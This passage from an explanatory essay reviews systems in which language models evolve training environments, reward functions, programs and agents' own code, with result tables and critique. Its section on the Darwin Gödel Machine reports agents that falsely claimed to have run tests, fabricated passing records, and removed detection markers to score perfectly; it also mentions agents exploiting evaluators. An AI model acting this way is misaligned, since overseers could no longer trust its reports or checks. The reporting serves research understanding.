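summed over the steps, where p is how common the situation or skill is. With logarithms to base 2, a step whose situation has a probability of 1/4 and whose skill has a probability of 1/8 adds 2 + 3 = 5 to the total. A task can therefore become harder through extra steps, rarer situations or rarer skills. The probabilities should come from general knowledge, which a research agent can gather on the web, and not from the agent in training. Otherwise the formula would measure that agent's weaknesses.

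Language-model agents carry out the changes in two checking loops. In the planning loop, one agent writes out the steps of the current task, alters them in one of the three ways, and revises the plan until a reviewer accepts it. In the building loop, another agent edits the environment and repairs it until it passes three checks:

- A reference solution passes the tests.
- An empty solution, which does nothing, fails them.
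- The environment meets a list of quality criteria.

During development, people also reviewed accepted environments and turned each fault they found into a new criterion, until they found no more.

The reference solution matters most after many rounds of change. At the two settings that made larger changes, the pass rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview all fell to zero within 15 generations. A working solution shows whether a task that no model passes is very hard or broken. But tests that accept the reference solution can still reject other correct ones, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Testing an empty solution also does little to detect cleverer ways of cheating. Only the quality criteria could catch these faults, and they depend on what the human reviewers had noticed.

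Fan and colleagues trained two open models for 200 steps on the evolved tasks. A scheduler moved on to the next version of a task once at least seven of the eight attempts passed. They compared this with merging hard tasks into bigger ones and with co-evolution, which writes new tasks around the model's observed failures. All three methods used Claude Opus 5 to build the same number of environments. The table gives the best score each reached on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of terminal tasks.

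| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Co-evolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |

For environment evolution, these peaks are improvements of 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. Choosing the best of about 20 checkpoints by their test scores inflates every method's results, and the results include no measure of how much repeated training runs would vary. But gaps of nine or ten points on both models are large enough to take seriously. Fan and colleagues attribute them to the limits of studying failures, since a model can reveal weaknesses only in situations it already reaches. Their method evolves tasks without using the model's performance, but it uses the model's pass rate to choose when to introduce them.

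Although the paper calls this process evolution, the environments don't compete to produce offspring. Each line continues from its last accepted version. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to online shopping and airline booking. Its software adds services, creates shortcuts between pieces of information or removes features, then checks that the altered system is consistent, runs, and contains the intended change. It used these three kinds of change to make 200 versions of a shop. Agents that relied on memories of earlier versions often used fewer tools but completed fewer tasks, because some of those memories were out of date. A designer who wants adaptable agents could use such a series instead of a fixed world, but someone still has to choose the kinds of change.

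### From writing rewards to evolving them

Eureka (2023) used a language model to write reward code for simulated robots. The model read the simulator's code and proposed several reward functions. Reinforcement learning trained a robot on each, and the model revised the best one after seeing how training had gone. The rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, Eureka automated only the rewards for steps toward a goal, since people had chosen the tasks and supplied a separate measure of success for ranking the robots.

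Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, also removed the goal. Their system evolves a population of pairs, each with a reward function and a policy (a controller trained to maximise that reward). In each generation, it tests every policy under every reward and records the results in a matrix. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher on its reward than every other policy and higher than random actions.

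An invented example with the lamp robot shows how the rule works:

| Policy trained for | Score for reaching the lamp | Score for speed | Score for staying near a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the lamp | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Staying near a wall | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The rule keeps the lamp and wall pairs. It removes the speed pair because the robot trained to reach the lamp is faster than the one trained for speed. The rule therefore removes rewards that are too hard to learn in the time allowed, as well as rewards on which another policy already scores higher. It resembles MAP-Elites, except that the software, rather than a designer, defines the niches.

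Two language-model roles produce the next generation. The Planner receives the survivors, the matrix and two summary numbers. It sets the number of new rewards, picks up to three parents for each, and writes an instruction for the change. The Mutator turns the instruction into code. If the code fails to run, the Mutator gets up to three more tries. Every new reward gets a new policy, trained from scratch, while surviving policies stay as they are.

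The program rescales each column of the matrix so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then computes the summary numbers from the result. Specialist quality is the average score of policies on their own rewards. Behavioural diversity measures how differently the policies perform across all the rewards. It ranges from 0, when their score profiles have the same shape, to 1, when the profiles have nothing in common. In the lamp example, quality is 0.92 and diversity is 0.67.

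Bolouri and colleagues used four simulated environments. In one, an agent moves cards numbered 1 to 8 between a deck, its hand and three places on a table. The others are a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". The team discarded the usual goals of the physical environments and ran each method three times in each environment. "Direct mutation" leaves out the Planner. "Independent generation" also leaves out the Planner, and writes each reward without showing the model any parents. The table gives averages for the final populations.

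| Environment | Quality: independent | Quality: direct | Quality: Habitats | Diversity: independent | Diversity: direct | Diversity: Habitats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Cart and pole | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Hopper | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Cheetah | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

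The Planner mainly affected diversity, which was highest under Habitats in every environment. Three runs are too few to establish most of the individual differences. With cards, for example, the standard deviation of diversity between runs was 0.20 under Habitats and 0.27 under direct mutation. The consistency across environments is more convincing, because if the three methods were equally good, a given one would come first in all four environments only about once in 81 times.

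A more basic problem with the diversity figures, which Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge, is that each method measures its policies against its own rewards, so the figures are on different scales. Total computation also varied, because the Planner set the number of offspring while the other methods made one per survivor.

They therefore added a common test of ten card tasks, fixed before evolution began. For each method, they drew 15 policies at random from the final survivors and froze them. They trained a small controller to choose among these policies at each step, and compared it with a policy trained on the task alone for 20,000 episodes. A tie counted as half a win.

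| Training of the chooser (episodes) | Independent generation | Direct mutation | Habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37% | 48% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 53% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 57% | 62% |

With half the training, the Habitats library did somewhat better than learning from scratch. But its final lead over direct mutation is five percentage points, or half a task out of ten. The Habitats chooser and the policy trained from scratch both scored exactly 10 on five of the tasks, so their scores differed only on the other five. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to produce the library, which was 300,000 episodes (15 policies at 20,000 each), not counting any policy that died out. If each new task saves 10,000 episodes, the library needs 30 tasks to make up for that training.

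Some of the evolved behaviour is attractive. One cheetah ran backwards smoothly, another crawled with its belly low, and a third jumped on the spot. In the card world, simple rewards for putting cards in ascending order led to rewards for equal spacing and then for consecutive numbers. In one run, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle outscored four specialists on their own rewards and eliminated them, and new puzzles took their place in later generations.

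Bolouri and colleagues' claim that these objectives arose without a target behaviour is too strong for their leading example, because the cheetah description given to both language models lists "running backward" among possible objectives. The card description likewise suggests arranging cards in patterns and matching values. Crawling and jumping on the spot don't appear in the cheetah's list, though it does mention holding a target height or posture. The instructions also call for simple and interesting rewards, and for the Planner to explore when diversity is low. The experiment shows that software can extend a list of goals and keep the results varied, but not what it would produce without human suggestions.

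The choice of language model also made a large difference. In the card world, Gemini 4 Argon produced 62% more final diversity than Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% more than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Specification gaming takes an unusual form in Habitats because the survival rule judges policies only by reward. By that standard, a policy that earns a high reward can't be gaming it. The Mutator's code can still fail to capture what the Planner requested, just as a fitness function can fail to capture what its designer intended. The rule would keep that code and its policy if the policy scored well.

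### Changes that aren't random

Most random changes to program text produce programs that don't run. A language model trained on a lot of code can instead propose a change that a programmer might try, much as Turing's experimenter would.

FunSearch, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, used this kind of variation in mathematics. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. Each coordinate can take three values, so the grid has 6,561 points. A language model wrote and revised a short function that ranked the points. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipped any that would complete a line, and counted the result. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Nobody had to know what a good set looked like, because a program could check the rule and count the points.

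AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, changes whole programs. Its developers tested the effect of removing one component at a time on two problems, including the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Results got worse when the model couldn't build on improved programs, when its instructions included less background, and when only a small language model was used, so informed proposals and selection both contributed to the results. Bolouri and colleagues point out that both systems use evaluators that people define in advance.

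*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge from feedback more cleanly. It asked language models to set the parameters of a test, such as the size of a grid or the number of operations, so that another model would get a chosen percentage right. The table shows how many percentage points the other model's result was from the target, on average.

| Method of choosing parameters | Arithmetic | Grid puzzles | Airline service |
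|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without seeing results | 21 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-5, without seeing results | 28 | 45 | 24 |
| Random changes, guided by results | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5, guided by results | 9 | 5 | 13 |

When GPT-5 couldn't see its results, it did worse than random choice on two of the three tests, and worse than random search with results on all three. A knowledgeable designer that could see its results did best. Each figure rests on only three repeats and has wide margins of error, so the small differences mean little. The tests also have only a few parameters, which suits random search. Knowledge should matter far more when searching over programs, where a random change usually breaks something.

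### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025, applied this method to the agent's own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has it modify its own tools and procedures while the underlying language model stays the same. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive improved less.

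Some of its agents falsely claimed to have run tests and produced fake records showing that the tests had passed. The developers then set the system to reduce such fabrications, and scored it with a program they had written to look for special markers in the records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the fabrication undetected.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent systems that change their own method of improvement. HyperAgents evolves the mechanism an agent uses to modify itself. SIA uses the agent's experience to select whether to change the software around a language model or the model's weights. RQGM evolves the evaluators along with the agents, and another agent uses results from both to guide the next steps.

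In the published results that Zong and colleagues collected, co-evolution usually improved performance, but the gains shrank toward a plateau. They hope that letting the method of improvement evolve too will overcome this plateau, but this is largely untested because very few systems do it in the full sense they describe. They also warn that scores can rise because agents are exploiting their evaluator, and recommend keeping some evaluators out of the loop. This matters most for a system like RQGM, whose evaluator changes with the agents and so cannot serve as a fixed standard.

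### What people still decide

| System | What software produces | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| POET | New terrains and exchanges of walkers | Types of obstacle, the walkers' score, admission limits |
| PAIRED | The layout of each world | Movable parts, the goal, the regret rule |
| OMNI-EPIC | Environments in code and judgements of interest | The writing from which the models learned what interests people |
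| Terminal environments | Harder versions of tasks | Starting tasks, validity checks, quality criteria |
| Eureka | Reward code | The task and a measure of success |
| Habitats | Reward functions and plans for new ones | The survival rule and examples of objectives |
| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | Changes to programs | The evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes to the agent's own code | The benchmark and the rules of the archive |

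These systems weaken the claim that a designer must reward each step toward the desired behaviour. In the earlier example, the score would not rise until a block of fifty bits was right, which takes about 10¹⁵ attempts by random redrawing. If a language model's knowledge gave it even a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing the right block, it would need about a thousand attempts on average, with no intermediate reward. The knowledge that Wolpert and Macready's theorem requires would then be in the way new candidates are generated rather than in the score.

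That knowledge comes mainly from human writing, so it is strongest where people have already solved similar problems. It may help less with the weights of a robot's neural network, which are only numbers. Still, FunSearch found a larger set than any previously known, so informed variation can go beyond what people have written down.

The need for a test of success has been harder to remove. PAIRED can generate mazes because it can check whether an agent reached the goal, and the terminal environments depend on tests that a reference solution must pass. Habitats comes closest to working without a chosen goal, and it produces a collection of skills that nobody specified. An engineer needs a measure of usefulness to find useful skills in that collection. Bolouri and colleagues wrote ten card tasks of their own for this purpose.
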